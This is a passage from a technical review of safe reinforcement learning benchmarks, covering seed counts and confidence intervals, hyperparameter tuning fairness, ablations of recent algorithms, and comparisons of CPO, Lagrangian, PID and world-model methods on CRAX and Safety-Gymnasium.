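where s is the standard deviation, n is the number of seeds, and t is a factor from statistical tables that grows when there are few seeds. If results roughly follow a bell curve, intervals calculated this way contain the algorithm's true mean 95% of the time. With three seeds, t is 4.30, so A's interval runs from 24.1 to 43.9 and B's from 23.0 to 33.0. The interval for the difference between them runs from about −2 to 14, so these runs can't rule out that B is the better algorithm.

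With ten seeds and the same means and standard deviations, t falls to 2.26. A's interval is then 31.1 to 36.9, and B's is 26.6 to 29.4. The interval for the difference is about 3 to 9, so the same lead of 6 is now good evidence that A is better than B.

Requiring two algorithms' intervals not to overlap is a stricter test than requiring the interval for their difference to exclude zero. Suppose two algorithms have means of 34 and 30, each with a standard deviation of 4 across ten seeds. Their intervals overlap, but the interval for the difference runs from 0.2 to 7.8. In *Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization*, Moghimi and Ávila Pires (2026) count their algorithm, UCP, as matching an older one when the two intervals overlap, so UCP could actually be better or worse in some of those matches.

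### How many seeds CRAX needs

Tomilin and colleagues measured how quickly confidence intervals shrink as seeds are added. They trained eight algorithms with 20 seeds on each of CRAX's eight level 1 tasks, for a total of 1,280 runs. Averaged over algorithms and over return and cost, the interval's half-width was about 90% of the mean with two seeds, 40% with three and 22% with five. They judged the gains after five seeds to be small and used ten for their main results.

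Whether those gains are small depends on how close the algorithms are in performance. If the spread between runs stayed the same, going from five seeds to 20 would cut a half-width of 22% to about 8%. The half-width also varies by task. With ten seeds, it was about 5% on Point Goal and Point Circle, but about 30% on Point Push, Spider Lift and Walker Pathway.

Even 5% noise is far too much to support some of CRAX's rankings. On level 1 of Point Goal, PPO-Lagrangian ranked ahead of FOCOPS by a cost difference of 0.2. Five per cent of 25 is 1.25, about six times that difference. With that much noise, establishing the difference would take nearly 600 seeds per algorithm.

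On the hardest tasks, the interval's half-width was still about 30% with 20 seeds, because some runs never learned a useful policy. A few seeds can miss these failures and give false confidence. On Reacher Reach and Point Push, the interval was narrower with three seeds than with 20, because the first three runs happened to agree. If one run in five fails, three seeds will include no failure about half the time. The three successful runs may then look consistent, and a reader can't tell from the interval that other runs would fail.

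### One failed run in five

A recent comparison seems to show this effect. *SGPC* (Liu, Zhang and Cong, 2026) proposes an addition to Lagrangian methods. During training, the addition searches near each action the policy proposes for one with a lower predicted cost, then pulls the policy towards that action. On PointGoal1, with five seeds, SAC-Lagrangian earned 25.6 with the addition and 20.6 without it. The standard deviations over all test episodes were 1.4 with it and 10.3 without it.

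Four runs at 25.7 and one at zero would produce almost exactly a mean of 20.6 and a standard deviation of 10.3. If that is what happened, the two algorithms' successful runs earned practically the same return, and the apparent gain comes from one failed run.

The same pattern appears in SGPC's results when its settings change. The search samples 64 actions by default on navigation tasks. With 16, 256 or 1,024 actions, the return on PointGoal1 was between 19.5 and 20.0, with a standard deviation of about 10 each time, which suggests a failed run. Only the default shows no sign of one. If each run has a one-in-five chance of failing at any setting, about a third of five-run sets will contain no failure, so the lack of a failure at 64 may be luck.

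SGPC's effect on cost is more convincing. Liu and colleagues also added it to TD3, another algorithm that learns from stored experience, and those runs show no sign of failure on this task. Adding SGPC barely changed the return, which was 23.3 with it and 23.5 without, but lowered the cost from 24.1 to 9.6. Both costs are within the limit of 25, so the improvement matters only to someone who wants a wider margin of safety.

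Testing each policy on more episodes measures that policy more precisely, but it doesn't solve the problem of failed runs because it doesn't show what the next training run will produce. Liu and colleagues tested each of their five policies on 100 episodes. Treating the 500 episodes as independent results would give SAC-Lagrangian's return a 95% interval of 20.6 ± 0.9. With one failure among five training runs, the half-width is about 14.

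### Two sets of results for Reacher Reach

Tomilin and colleagues published two sets of results for the same algorithms on level 1 of Reacher Reach. Their main evaluation used ten seeds. Their tests of different settings also included the default settings, run with three seeds. These default runs used the same settings as the main evaluation and the same number of training steps, 500 million.

| Algorithm | Return with three seeds | Return with ten seeds |
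|---|---|---|
| FOCOPS | 120.7 | 149.4 |
| PPO-PID | 67.9 | 89.4 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 56.8 | 100.2 |
| P3O | 31.4 | 98.6 |
| Sauté | 24.8 | 176.6 |

Sauté ranks last with three seeds but first with ten. PPO-PID beats PPO-Lagrangian in one set and loses to it in the other. P3O is far behind PPO-Lagrangian with three seeds but nearly ties with it with ten. If the ten PPO-Lagrangian runs include the original three, the other seven must have averaged about 119, more than twice the average of those three.

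Chance may not be the whole explanation, because all five algorithms scored lower with three seeds. If each algorithm were equally likely to score higher or lower, independently of the others, all five would score lower about one time in 32. The algorithms may have shared unlucky seeds, or the two sets may differ in some way that isn't visible in the settings. A general difference in how Tomilin and colleagues measured return is unlikely, because on Point Goal the two sets agree to within 3% for all five algorithms. Whatever the cause, a researcher who ran only three seeds would have dismissed the algorithm that won the full evaluation.

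### One setting on Point Push

PPO limits each policy update with a setting called the clip, which has nothing to do with safety. After collecting a batch of experience, PPO computes the ratio of each action's probability under the new policy to its probability under the old one. With a clip of 0.3, moving that ratio beyond 0.7 or 1.3 doesn't improve PPO's objective any further. With a clip of 0.1, the range is 0.9 to 1.1, so the policy changes more gradually.

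CRAX's default settings come from Brax, a suite of robot tasks without safety constraints. To see how much these settings matter, Tomilin and colleagues changed them one at a time on three level 1 tasks, using three seeds and training each run for 300 million steps. The table shows average returns on Point Push. The entropy bonus rewards the policy for varying its actions, which encourages exploration.

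| Settings | PPO-Lagrangian | PPO-PID | P3O | FOCOPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 25.3 | 31.4 | 34.0 | 50.3 |
| Clip of 0.1 instead of 0.3 | 81.2 | 81.4 | 82.1 | Has no clip |
| Entropy bonus of 0.02 instead of 0.005 | 70.1 | 69.7 | 74.5 | 29.3 |
| No entropy bonus | 4.7 | 4.0 | 9.8 | 53.5 |
| Learning rate of 0.001 instead of 0.0005 | 51.4 | 58.4 | 60.2 | 47.7 |

At default settings, FOCOPS gets twice the return of PPO-Lagrangian. Lowering PPO-Lagrangian's clip value more than triples its return, putting it well ahead of FOCOPS, while its cost barely changes, from 24.6 to 24.9. A clip value of 0.2 also raises its return, to 74.7.

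FOCOPS also improved with a looser limit on how far its new policy could move from the old one, reaching a return of 71.2 with a cost of 24.0. It still trailed PPO-Lagrangian, even though it trained for longer in those runs (500 million steps). But the tests changed only one setting at a time, and a combination of changes might help either algorithm further.

Giving FOCOPS and PPO-Lagrangian the same settings doesn't make the comparison fair, because the winner can depend on which settings are used. FOCOPS won by 50.3 to 25.3 when both had an entropy bonus of 0.005, but PPO-Lagrangian won by 70.1 to 29.3 when both had 0.02. The order also reversed on Reacher Reach, where FOCOPS led by 112.9 to 38.0 at default settings and PPO-Lagrangian led by 117.3 to 111.5 with the larger entropy bonus.

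Three seeds are few for a task as variable as Point Push, and picking the best of many settings exaggerates the benefit of tuning. Suppose eleven settings are equally good, and runs have a standard deviation of 25% of the mean. With three seeds per setting, the best of the eleven will look about 23% better than average through luck alone. The clip's effect is much larger than that and appears in three related algorithms, so it is probably real. Its exact size is less certain. The usual way to check it is to rerun the chosen setting with new seeds.

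CRAX's main evaluation still uses the default settings from Brax, and FOCOPS wins level 1 of Point Push there. That result shows which algorithm does better with those settings, but it is weak evidence of which is better when both are tuned.

Cost varied much less than return. On Point Goal and Point Push, PPO-Lagrangian, PPO-PID and FOCOPS kept cost within about 1.5 of the limit in all but one of the configurations tested, as expected of methods that aim for the limit. Retuning is therefore less likely to overturn a finding that one of these algorithms keeps cost near the limit than a finding that it earns the most reward.

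Sauté, by contrast, can work or fail depending on its own safety settings. One of these is a discount factor for its cost budget. At 0.95, Sauté had costs of 84 to 102 on the three tasks, well over the limit. At 0.999, it met the limit on all three but had a negative return on both Point tasks. A team that used either value for its Sauté baseline could easily beat it.

### Who tunes the older methods

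Researchers who propose an algorithm usually know it well and have a reason to keep adjusting it until it works. They often take the older algorithms from a library and run them with the default settings, which may suit other tasks, a different amount of training or a different cost limit. The new algorithm can then win because its settings fit the test, even if its safety mechanism adds nothing.

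Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods*, borrow ADRC, a control engineering technique that estimates disturbances and cancels them. They measured how often the safety cost exceeded its limit during training. On a task where a racing car drives to goals, PPO's violation rate was 84% with an ordinary multiplier, 79% with a PID multiplier and 33% with their ADRC multiplier. But changing one ADRC setting from 0.01 to 1 raised its violation rate from 20% to 70%, a difference of 50 percentage points, which is slightly larger than ADRC's 46-point lead over PID.

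The paper also proves that the PID multiplier is a special case of ADRC with particular settings, so some of ADRC's advantage may come from better settings that a PID user could also have found. The sensitivity tests on this task varied ADRC's settings but kept PID as a fixed reference. However, ADRC had the lowest violation rate with all four base algorithms on both tasks that the paper compares most fully, although some leads were only two or three points.

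Using the same settings for two versions of an algorithm can create a difference between them, as Wagner and colleagues found with SB-TRPO. The algorithm's safety bias setting controls how much of each update goes towards reducing cost. One version estimates the value of actions directly from recorded episodes, and the other uses a second neural network. At a safety bias of 0.75, the first version was safer but earned less reward. When Wagner and colleagues raised the second version's safety bias to 0.8, the two reached similar levels of safety and reward. Anyone who had compared them only at 0.75 might have concluded that the first method of estimation was inherently safer.

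The multiplier in Lagrangian methods often causes problems. In a EurIPS workshop paper, *An Empirical Study of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025) trained policies with many fixed values of the multiplier and plotted the resulting return and cost. Performance was highly sensitive to the value, and they found no general rule for choosing a good one. Automatic updates could match and sometimes exceed the best fixed value, but they oscillated. PID control reduced the oscillations but needed careful tuning to do better consistently.

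PPO-PID has a setting that controls how strongly the multiplier reacts to the current violation. In CRAX's tests, raising it from 1 to 30 halved the return on Reacher Reach, from 81.2 to 40.5. On Point Goal, the same change hardly affected return but lowered the cost from 28.3 to 25.1. A value that looks best on one task can therefore break the cost limit on another. These figures are rough because each value was tested with only three seeds.

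### Gains that come from the base algorithm

Many new safe algorithms also replace the underlying reinforcement learning algorithm, so part of any gain may come from faster or more stable learning in general.

Moghimi and Ávila Pires tested this directly with UCP. Like Sauté, UCP gives the policy a running total of its cost. It also penalises only the cost above a budget, so safe episodes can't offset bad ones. UCP builds on SAC and adds a network that predicts the whole range of possible returns and costs instead of just their averages. On CarGoal1, it earned a return of 33.3 at a cost of 11.0. The best earlier return Moghimi and Ávila Pires knew of, among methods that met the cost limit without a learned world model, was 22.1.

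They then removed UCP's new safety features, leaving an ordinary Lagrangian method on the same base. It earned 36.7 at a cost of 19.2, which is also within the limit of 25. By the usual rule, this simpler version ranks above UCP. It beats the earlier result by 14.6 points, compared with 11.2 for UCP, so the safety features can't explain why UCP's return is higher than the earlier result on this task.

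The safety features do have benefits that the usual rule doesn't count. UCP exceeded the budget in 9% of episodes and the simpler version in 29%. A user can also give UCP a different budget after training, whereas the simpler version needs a new training run for each budget. These are good reasons to use UCP, but someone who saw only a table of average return and cost would credit it with the wrong advantage.

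Liu and colleagues trained each method for three million steps on PointGoal1, where CPO scored 7.1, SAC-Lagrangian 20.6 and SAC with SGPC, the new method, 25.6. SAC-Lagrangian's lead over CPO was almost three quarters as large as the new method's. The short training also puts CPO at a disadvantage because CPO discards its experience after each update, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that such methods may need more steps. In OmniSafe's benchmark, CPO trained for more than three times as long and scored 20.5 on the standard version of the task.

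The best base algorithm can also vary by task. On level 1 of CRAX's Humanoid Height, SAC-Lagrangian earned a reward of 4,988 and PPO-Lagrangian earned 2,719, although both use a Lagrange multiplier in much the same way. On Point Goal, PPO-Lagrangian earned the higher reward. To isolate the effect of a new safety mechanism, researchers need to test it and the old one with the same base algorithm.

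Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning*, do this for most of their comparisons. Their algorithm, SAC-ALaM, trains a network that sets a separate multiplier for each situation the robot encounters. They also combined SAC with four rival ways of setting the multiplier, and tested a version of SAC-ALaM that updates the multiplier network in the conventional way. That version oscillated more and performed worse than the full SAC-ALaM, which is fairly direct evidence that the new update helps.

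### Seeds and tuning in five recent papers

The table compares practices in five papers from 2025 and 2026. The selection is too small and unsystematic to show how common each practice is.

| Work | Tasks | Seeds | Spread reported | Cost limit | Older methods | Tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB-TRPO (2025) | 7 | 5 | Standard deviation | 0 | Ten from SafePO | SafePO defaults for older methods; safety bias tested from 0.6 to 0.9 |
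| UCP (2026) | 22 | 5 | 95% interval | 25 | OmniSafe methods based on PPO, SAC and TD3 | Authors retuned the older methods |
| SGPC (2026) | 8 | 5 | Standard deviation | 25; also 15 and 5 on four tasks | Seven, mostly from OmniSafe | Mostly library defaults for older methods; two SGPC settings tested on three tasks |
| SAC-ALaM (2026) | 8 | 5 | 95% interval | 0.1 on predicted future cost in each state | Seven, four of them on the same SAC base | No tuning of older methods described |
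| CRAX (2026) | 8, at three levels | 10 | 95% interval | 25 | PPO and seven safe methods | Defaults in the main results; separate tests on three tasks |

All four papers that propose an algorithm used five seeds. In CRAX's study, five seeds gave an average half-width of 22%. The figure will differ on other tasks, but it is a reason to be cautious about small leads in any of these papers.

Some of the papers also use "±" in their tables for the standard deviation across runs, while others use it for a 95% confidence interval for the mean. With five seeds, that interval extends 1.24 standard deviations on each side of the mean, so the same runs look more consistent in a paper that reports standard deviations.

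In their comparison with UCP, Moghimi and Ávila Pires report that retuning improved several of the older methods, particularly on tasks where the robot presses buttons. On the velocity tasks, they tried four cost budgets for UCP after training and reported the best result that stayed within the limit. Most of the older methods can't change their budget without retraining. UCP's flexibility is convenient, but it also gave UCP four chances at a good score.

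SAC-ALaM's overall ranking depends on how the paper combines tasks. For each task, the paper rescales the results so that the highest value becomes 1 and the lowest becomes 0. If every algorithm earned between 100 and 101, the best would still score 1 and the worst 0. Small differences on an easy task can therefore count as much as large differences on a hard one.

Results for older methods don't transfer easily between these papers either. On CarGoal1, Liu and colleagues report a return of 34.8 and a cost of 23.1 for an older method, SAC with a PID multiplier. That return is slightly above UCP's and far above the 22.1 that Moghimi and Ávila Pires give as the best earlier result of its kind. But Liu and colleagues' robot had lidar with 90 sectors for each type of object, instead of the standard 16.

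### Better statistics, fairer tuning and other kinds of experiment

Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, proposed ways to draw more reliable conclusions from a few runs. They recommend calculating an interval for an algorithm's score on the whole suite, using the runs from every task. Five seeds on eight tasks give 40 runs, which support a firmer conclusion than the five runs from a single task. To calculate the interval, researchers repeatedly draw runs at random from the results and recalculate the score. Agarwal and colleagues also recommend the interquartile mean, the average of the middle half of the runs, because a single extreme run can distort an ordinary mean.

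The interquartile mean works well for return but can hide unsafe runs when used for cost. On the velocity task for HalfCheetah, a running robot, Liu and colleagues report that SAC-Lagrangian had an average cost of 195 with a standard deviation of 389. Those figures would fit four runs with almost no cost and one with a cost of about 976, in which the robot broke the speed limit at nearly every step. The interquartile mean would discard that run and make the algorithm look almost perfectly safe. Publishing the final cost of every run, or the share of runs that met the limit, would avoid this problem.

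An interval for the whole suite also can't show which algorithm is best on a particular task. FOCOPS does well on CRAX's navigation tasks but barely learns to walk on several others, so its average describes neither group. No interval corrects for poor tuning, either. With enough seeds, a researcher could establish that FOCOPS beats PPO-Lagrangian on Point Push at a clip of 0.3, but the result would still reverse at 0.1.

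Equal tuning budgets address that problem. Researchers test the same number of settings for each algorithm, with the same number of seeds, then run the best setting again with new seeds. Ideally, they tune on different tasks from the ones they report. Testing eleven settings for each of eight algorithms on eight tasks, with three seeds per setting, takes 2,112 runs. That is slightly more than CRAX's main evaluation, so it would take about two weeks on the same hardware.

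Giving each algorithm an equal number of trials is still only roughly fair. PPO-PID has three settings for its multiplier alone, so eleven trials explore it less thoroughly than they would an algorithm with one setting. Older algorithms may also start with better defaults because other researchers have spent years tuning them. Publishing the results for every setting tried, as Tomilin and colleagues do, lets readers see whether an algorithm wins across a wide range of settings or only at one of them.

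Jordan, White and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking is Limited in Reinforcement Learning Research*, doubt that better benchmarking is enough. They argue that rigorous comparisons will often need more computation than researchers have available, and that the field should also run experiments designed to explain how an algorithm behaves. Tomilin and colleagues are more hopeful and present fast simulation as the way to make large, careful comparisons routine.

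CRAX weakens the argument about computation, at least for tasks that run well on a graphics processor, but it helps less with explaining why an algorithm does well. The most informative result about UCP came from removing its safety features and retraining it on the same task, which took only a handful of extra runs. A ranking of 20 algorithms would have shown that UCP beat the older methods, but not that its base algorithm was responsible. An engineer choosing between existing algorithms still needs the ranking, preferably on tasks like the ones the robot will face. A researcher who claims that a new safety mechanism improves return gets better evidence from comparing results with and without it, and that comparison takes less computation.

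## What successive comparisons from 2017 to 2026 show

A claim of improvement becomes more credible when researchers retest it on tasks that the method's inventors did not choose. CPO has a long record of such tests, including a reversal.

### CPO against Lagrangian methods

In 2017, Achiam and colleagues reported that CPO enforced cost limits better than a Lagrangian method. Two years later, Ray and colleagues ran both kinds of algorithm on Safety Gym's 18 constrained environments and found the opposite. Achiam co-wrote both papers, so the second team had no obvious reason to make CPO look bad.

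They trained every algorithm with three seeds per environment, networks of the same size and a cost limit of 25. They tuned each type of algorithm by hand until it performed reasonably, and warn that the results don't show the best any of them can do. The table gives return and violation for each robot as fractions of PPO's figures.

| Robot | CPO return | CPO violation | TRPO-Lagrangian return | TRPO-Lagrangian violation | PPO-Lagrangian return | PPO-Lagrangian violation |
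|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point | 1.005 | 0.353 | 0.565 | 0.014 | 0.348 | 0.054 |
| Car | 0.794 | 0.361 | 0.374 | 0.022 | 0.373 | 0.004 |
| Doggo | 0.552 | 1.065 | 0.054 | 0.019 | 0.000 | 0.021 |

CPO got more reward than either Lagrangian method on every robot but never came close to meeting the cost limit. Ray and colleagues attribute this to errors in CPO's approximations of how an update will change cost. They infer that Safety Gym's tasks are harder than those researchers had previously used to test CPO.

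Ray and colleagues left out the failure predictor, a learned estimate of coming danger that most of the 2017 experiments added to CPO's cost signal, which may also have contributed to the 2019 result. Including it would have raised the costs and probably made CPO's behavior more cautious. The 2019 result is therefore not a direct test of the 2017 algorithm. Running CPO with and without the predictor on the same tasks would show how much it matters.

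Later results mostly support the reversal, though less strongly for TRPO-Lagrangian, which extends the same base algorithm as CPO. In the tests by Ji and colleagues, CPO and TRPO-Lagrangian each met the limit on 8 of 20 navigation tasks, while PPO-Lagrangian met it on 14. But CPO's violations were larger, with an excess cost averaging 57% of the limit over the 20 tasks, compared with 35% for TRPO-Lagrangian. They also tested versions in which several agents jointly control one robot. The multi-agent version of CPO exceeded the limit on four of seven velocity tasks, while the Lagrangian version met it on all seven and had a slightly higher average return.

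CPO also exceeded a limit of 25 on six of the eight tasks in the 2026 tests by Liu and colleagues. Those runs were short, and they are not a fully independent confirmation because the CPO code came from OmniSafe, which shares many developers with SafePO.

The ranking changes again when the cost limit is zero. In Wagner and colleagues' experiments, CPO had a lower average cost than TRPO-Lagrangian on all seven tasks, but a negative return on five of them. This may be because CPO has a fallback step that only reduces cost. When the limit is zero, nearly every violation triggers that step, so the robot becomes safer but learns little of the task. CPO can often pursue reward when the limit is 25, and errors in its predictions then push it over the limit. The 2019 finding therefore applies to positive limits.

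### PID control of the multiplier

After Safety Gym, the Lagrangian approach looked like the better one to develop, but its cost still swung above and below the limit during training. In 2020, Stooke and colleagues, including Achiam, kept the Lagrange multiplier and used PID control to reduce those swings.

Later tests gave conflicting results on how much PID control helped. In 2022, Sootla and colleagues reported that, after tuning, it gave no significant improvement over TRPO-Lagrangian. A year later, Ji and colleagues found that, during training, PPO with a PID multiplier entered their "Strongly Unsafe" category less often than PPO-Lagrangian, with similar returns, and concluded that PID control improved safety.

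Their table of final results is less favourable to PPO-PID, which met the limit on only 9 of the 20 navigation tasks, compared with 14 for PPO-Lagrangian, and had a lower typical return. PPO-PID did better on the six velocity tasks, meeting the limit on all of them and averaging about 60% of PPO's return. PPO-Lagrangian met the limit on five and averaged 55%.

Tomilin and colleagues found a similar split on CRAX. PPO-PID had smaller violations than PPO-Lagrangian during training, but its final policies met the limit in only 79% of the 24 combinations of task and level, compared with 96% for PPO-Lagrangian.

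This gap makes PPO-PID look worse than it is. All five of its failures had costs between 25.2 and 26.5, so with a tolerance of 2 points, both algorithms would count as safe in all 24 combinations. Their returns are also evenly matched, with PPO-Lagrangian higher in 12 combinations, PPO-PID higher in 11, and one tie.

Liu and colleagues also compared ordinary and PID multipliers, although their paper's purpose was to evaluate a different method. They applied both kinds to SAC and TD3 on eight tasks. The PID versions met the limit in 11 of 16 cases and the ordinary versions in 9. The worst results differed more. The highest average cost on any task was 34 with PID control and 195 without it, though the 195 probably comes from one failed run out of five.

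PID control therefore seems to reduce swings in cost, as its designers intended. This is valuable when training on a physical robot, but these tests give little reason to prefer PID control if only the quality of the final policy matters.

### Eight algorithms on Safety-Gymnasium

The table summarises how eight constrained algorithms did on the 20 navigation tasks that Ji and colleagues used, all at level 1. A win means the highest return among the algorithms that met the cost limit. Average excess is the cost above the limit as a fraction of the limit, with tasks inside the limit counting as zero. Median return is a fraction of PPO's return. PCPO is a variant of CPO that first updates the policy for reward and then moves it back towards the policies predicted to be safe.

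| Algorithm | Year | Tasks within the limit | Wins | Average excess | Median return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | 2017 | 8 | 3 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| RCPO | 2018 | 7 | 4 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 2019 | 8 | 4 | 0.35 | 0.66 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 2019 | 14 | 4 | 0.23 | 0.26 |
| PPO-PID | 2020 | 9 | 2 | 0.49 | 0.12 |
| PCPO | 2020 | 9 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| FOCOPS | 2020 | 7 | 0 | 0.81 | 0.30 |
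| CUP | 2022 | 11 | 2 | 0.80 | 0.25 |

The newer algorithms did not do better than the older ones. The four oldest won 15 of the 19 tasks on which any constrained algorithm met the limit. None met it on the remaining task, in which a racing car presses buttons. FOCOPS won no tasks and, on average, exceeded the limit by the most.

Many of the wins are narrow, and the published table has no error bars. On one task, PPO-PID won with a return of zero because every other algorithm exceeded the limit. The results are good evidence that the later algorithms brought no large, general improvement at level 1 in this library, but they aren't enough to rank the eight algorithms reliably.

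On the velocity tasks, four of the 48 results in Ji and colleagues' table exceed the cost limit, although they write that all the safe algorithms kept their average cost within it. TRPO-Lagrangian's cost was 2.38 times the limit on the humanoid task and 1.01 times the limit on HalfCheetah. On the swimmer task, PPO-Lagrangian reached 1.11 times the limit and FOCOPS 1.30. Each algorithm's average over all six tasks is within the limit. But TRPO-Lagrangian's average is 0.98 times the limit even though its humanoid policy breaks the speed limit on about 60 steps per episode.

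Constrained training worked on these tasks. PPO-Lagrangian cut PPO's cost by 98% and its return by 45%. Some loss of return is unavoidable because the robots earn reward for speed.

Results on Doggo, the four-legged robot, improved between 2019 and 2023 without a new algorithm. In 2019, Ray and colleagues found that ordinary algorithms could teach Doggo to walk but that constrained ones struggled to teach it to walk safely. In the 2023 results for level 1, CPO reached 30% of PPO's return on Doggo Goal with costs at half the limit, and TRPO-Lagrangian reached 53% on Doggo Push while meeting the limit. Even with its level 2 returns counted as zero, TRPO-Lagrangian averaged 12% of PPO's return over the six Doggo tasks in 2023, up from 5% in 2019. The gain probably comes from the code, the settings or changes to the environment. A team that tested a new algorithm on Doggo and compared it only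 with the 2019 figures could have credited this gain to its algorithm.

### Newer algorithms on CRAX

CRAX gives a more favourable picture of newer algorithms. The table shows how often six of them won and how often they met the limit across the 24 combinations of task and level.

| Algorithm | Year | Wins at level 1 | Wins at level 2 | Wins at level 3 | Total wins | Met the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
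| PPO-Lagrangian | 2019 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 96% |
| PPO-PID | 2020 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 79% |
| FOCOPS | 2020 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 6 | 83% |
| CRPO | 2021 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 3 | 58% |
| Sauté | 2022 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 25% |
| P3O | 2022 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 8 | 71% |

PPO, which ignores cost, had two wins, and PPO with a fixed penalty had one. Tomilin and colleagues call P3O and FOCOPS the strongest baselines and conclude that no method dominates.

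The case for P3O is stronger in a direct comparison with PPO-Lagrangian. PPO-Lagrangian met the cost limit in all 17 combinations where P3O did, but P3O earned more reward in 14 of them, including all 12 at levels 2 and 3. Its leads ranged from tiny to very large. On Point Goal, P3O earned 64 at level 2 and 56 at level 3, while PPO-Lagrangian earned 17 and 7. PPO-Lagrangian's cost at level 2 was only 7.3, less than half the limit.

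P3O exceeded the limit at all three levels of Point Push and Point Circle, by 0.6 to 4.0. Its only other failure was on Point Goal, where it exceeded the limit by 0.2. Because the failures are concentrated in certain tasks, P3O seems to settle slightly above the limit on them, which repeating the training would not fix.

These runs used default settings. When Tomilin and colleagues reduced PPO's clipping parameter on three level 1 tasks, P3O's return was only about 1% higher than PPO-Lagrangian's on two tasks and 7% higher on the third. They did not tune this parameter at levels 2 and 3, where P3O's advantage is largest, so better settings might narrow the gap there.

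The FOCOPS results show that performance on one suite can be a poor predictor of performance on another. Five of its six CRAX wins came on Point tasks, which are navigation tasks, yet it won none of Safety-Gymnasium's navigation tasks. Sauté aims to keep practically every episode within the cost limit, but its average cost exceeded that limit in three quarters of the combinations. However, it is also the method most sensitive to its own safety settings.

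A different training schedule can help more than a different algorithm. Tomilin and colleagues trained agents on levels 1, 2 and 3 in turn, dividing the usual number of steps equally among the levels, and compared them with agents trained only on level 3. The gradual schedule improved results on Walker Pathway and Humanoid Height, and on Reacher Reach for every method except PPO-PID. It didn't help on Point Goal. They also tried training PPO without a constraint and then switching to a safe algorithm. After the switch, every method except FOCOPS exceeded the safety limit on Reacher Reach, which suggests that unsafe behavior can be hard to unlearn.

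### Memory and world models

In 2019, Ray and colleagues proposed that a successful new algorithm on Safety Gym should raise return, lower the cost incurred during training, and still finish with a policy that meets the cost limit. They expected large, consistent gains to require new ideas, and they singled out algorithms that store past experience or learn a model of the world, because these might learn from fewer accidents.

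The evidence on whether storing experience helps varies with the length of training. In Liu and colleagues' three-million-step runs, SAC-Lagrangian, which stores its experience, earned far more reward than CPO on PointGoal1. After 500 million steps in CRAX, Tomilin and colleagues found SAC-Lagrangian and PPO-Lagrangian about equally good across four tasks. SAC-Lagrangian met the limit on all four, but with costs of only 5.4 on Point Goal and 0.4 on Ant Velocity, where it also earned less reward. Storing experience seems to help most when experience is scarce, as it would be on a physical robot. Neither comparison measures total accidents during training, which the prediction was about.

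The best-known claim for world models on these tasks may be that of Huang, Ji and colleagues (2023), in *SafeDreamer*. Their algorithm extends Dreamer, which learns to predict what will follow from an action and can then practise on imagined experience. SafeDreamer also predicts cost. In one version, it plans before every action:

1. It compresses the robot's current observation into a short internal description.
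2. It samples many possible action sequences, some at random and some from a policy that pursues reward, and predicts the reward and cost of each.
3. It scales each sequence's predicted cost up to a full episode and compares the result with the limit.
4. If enough sequences are within the limit, it ranks those by predicted reward. Otherwise, it ranks all the sequences by predicted cost, lowest first.
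5. It samples new sequences similar to the best ones and repeats the process several times. The robot then carries out the first action of a resulting sequence, and planning starts again.

Suppose a 15-step sequence has a predicted cost of 0.3. At that rate, a 1,000-step episode would have a cost of 0.3 / 15 × 1,000 = 20, which is within a limit of 25. A sequence of the same length with a predicted cost of 0.5 would give about 33, so the planner would reject it if it had enough safer options.

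A second version subtracts a weighted cost when it ranks the safe sequences and sets the weight with the PID multiplier of Stooke and colleagues. Planning before every action is slow, so a third version uses the world model only in training, where a policy learns from imagined sequences of 15 steps.

Huang and colleagues report nearly zero cost on various Safety-Gymnasium tasks, both with ordinary sensors and with camera images alone, and better results than competing methods, whether or not those methods use a world model. They attribute the failures of earlier safe world models to inaccurate predictions of safety. If the result holds widely, it is a larger advance than any of the changes to the multiplier. Wagner and colleagues tested eleven algorithms without a world model, and none got close to zero cost on the hard goal tasks, even with a cost limit of zero.

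Four of SafeDreamer's five authors also worked on Safety-Gymnasium, so tests by other teams on other suites would be very useful. Recent comparisons by Tomilin and colleagues, Wagner and colleagues, and Liu and colleagues included no methods with a world model, so they left out SafeDreamer. Winning in one of those papers therefore does not show that an algorithm beats SafeDreamer.

The 2019 prediction was that a world model would need fewer unsafe events during training. Nearly zero cost at the end of training would not settle this either, because a world model has to be trained on some unsafe events before it can predict them. The direct test is to train SafeDreamer and PPO-Lagrangian for the same number of steps and compare their cost rates.

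### SB-TRPO and the zero limit

SB-TRPO, the 2025 algorithm of Wagner and colleagues, addresses CPO's tendency to produce safe but useless policies when the limit is zero. In their small example of the problem, an agent can move from a first state to a second, where one action earns a reward and another is unsafe. The best policy is to move to the second state and take the rewarded action. But an untrained agent sometimes takes the unsafe one, so under CPO it learns to avoid the second state and never earns the full reward.

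CPO's cost-reducing step cuts cost as much as possible. SB-TRPO asks for only a fraction β of that reduction and uses the remaining freedom to increase reward. It calculates one step that is best for reward and another that is best for cost, then mixes them:

step = (1 − μ) × reward step + μ × cost step,

where μ is the smallest weight that achieves the required reduction. Suppose the cost step would lower cost by 2, the reward step would raise it by 1, and β is 0.7. The required reduction is 1.4. Setting μ to 0.8 gives a predicted change of 0.2 × 1 − 0.8 × 2 = −1.4, exactly the amount needed. With β at 1, the ideal version of the rule is the same as CPO's. Wagner and colleagues prove that the ideal version with β below 1 eventually reaches the lowest possible cost, and the best reward available at that cost, in problems with finitely many states and actions. The proof doesn't cover the neural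 network version.

The table compares SB-TRPO with CPO and with the older method with the highest safe reward among those that avoided violations in at least half their episodes. Each cell gives the safe reward, then the share of episodes without a violation.

| Task | SB-TRPO | CPO | Best older method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car Circle | 7.5; 0.99 | 0.96; 0.99 | TRPO-Lagrangian: 11; 0.81 |
| Point Push | 0.33; 0.79 | −1.2; 0.77 | P3O: 0.23; 0.78 |
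| Car Push | 0.38; 0.71 | −1.3; 0.93 | P3O: 0.29; 0.76 |
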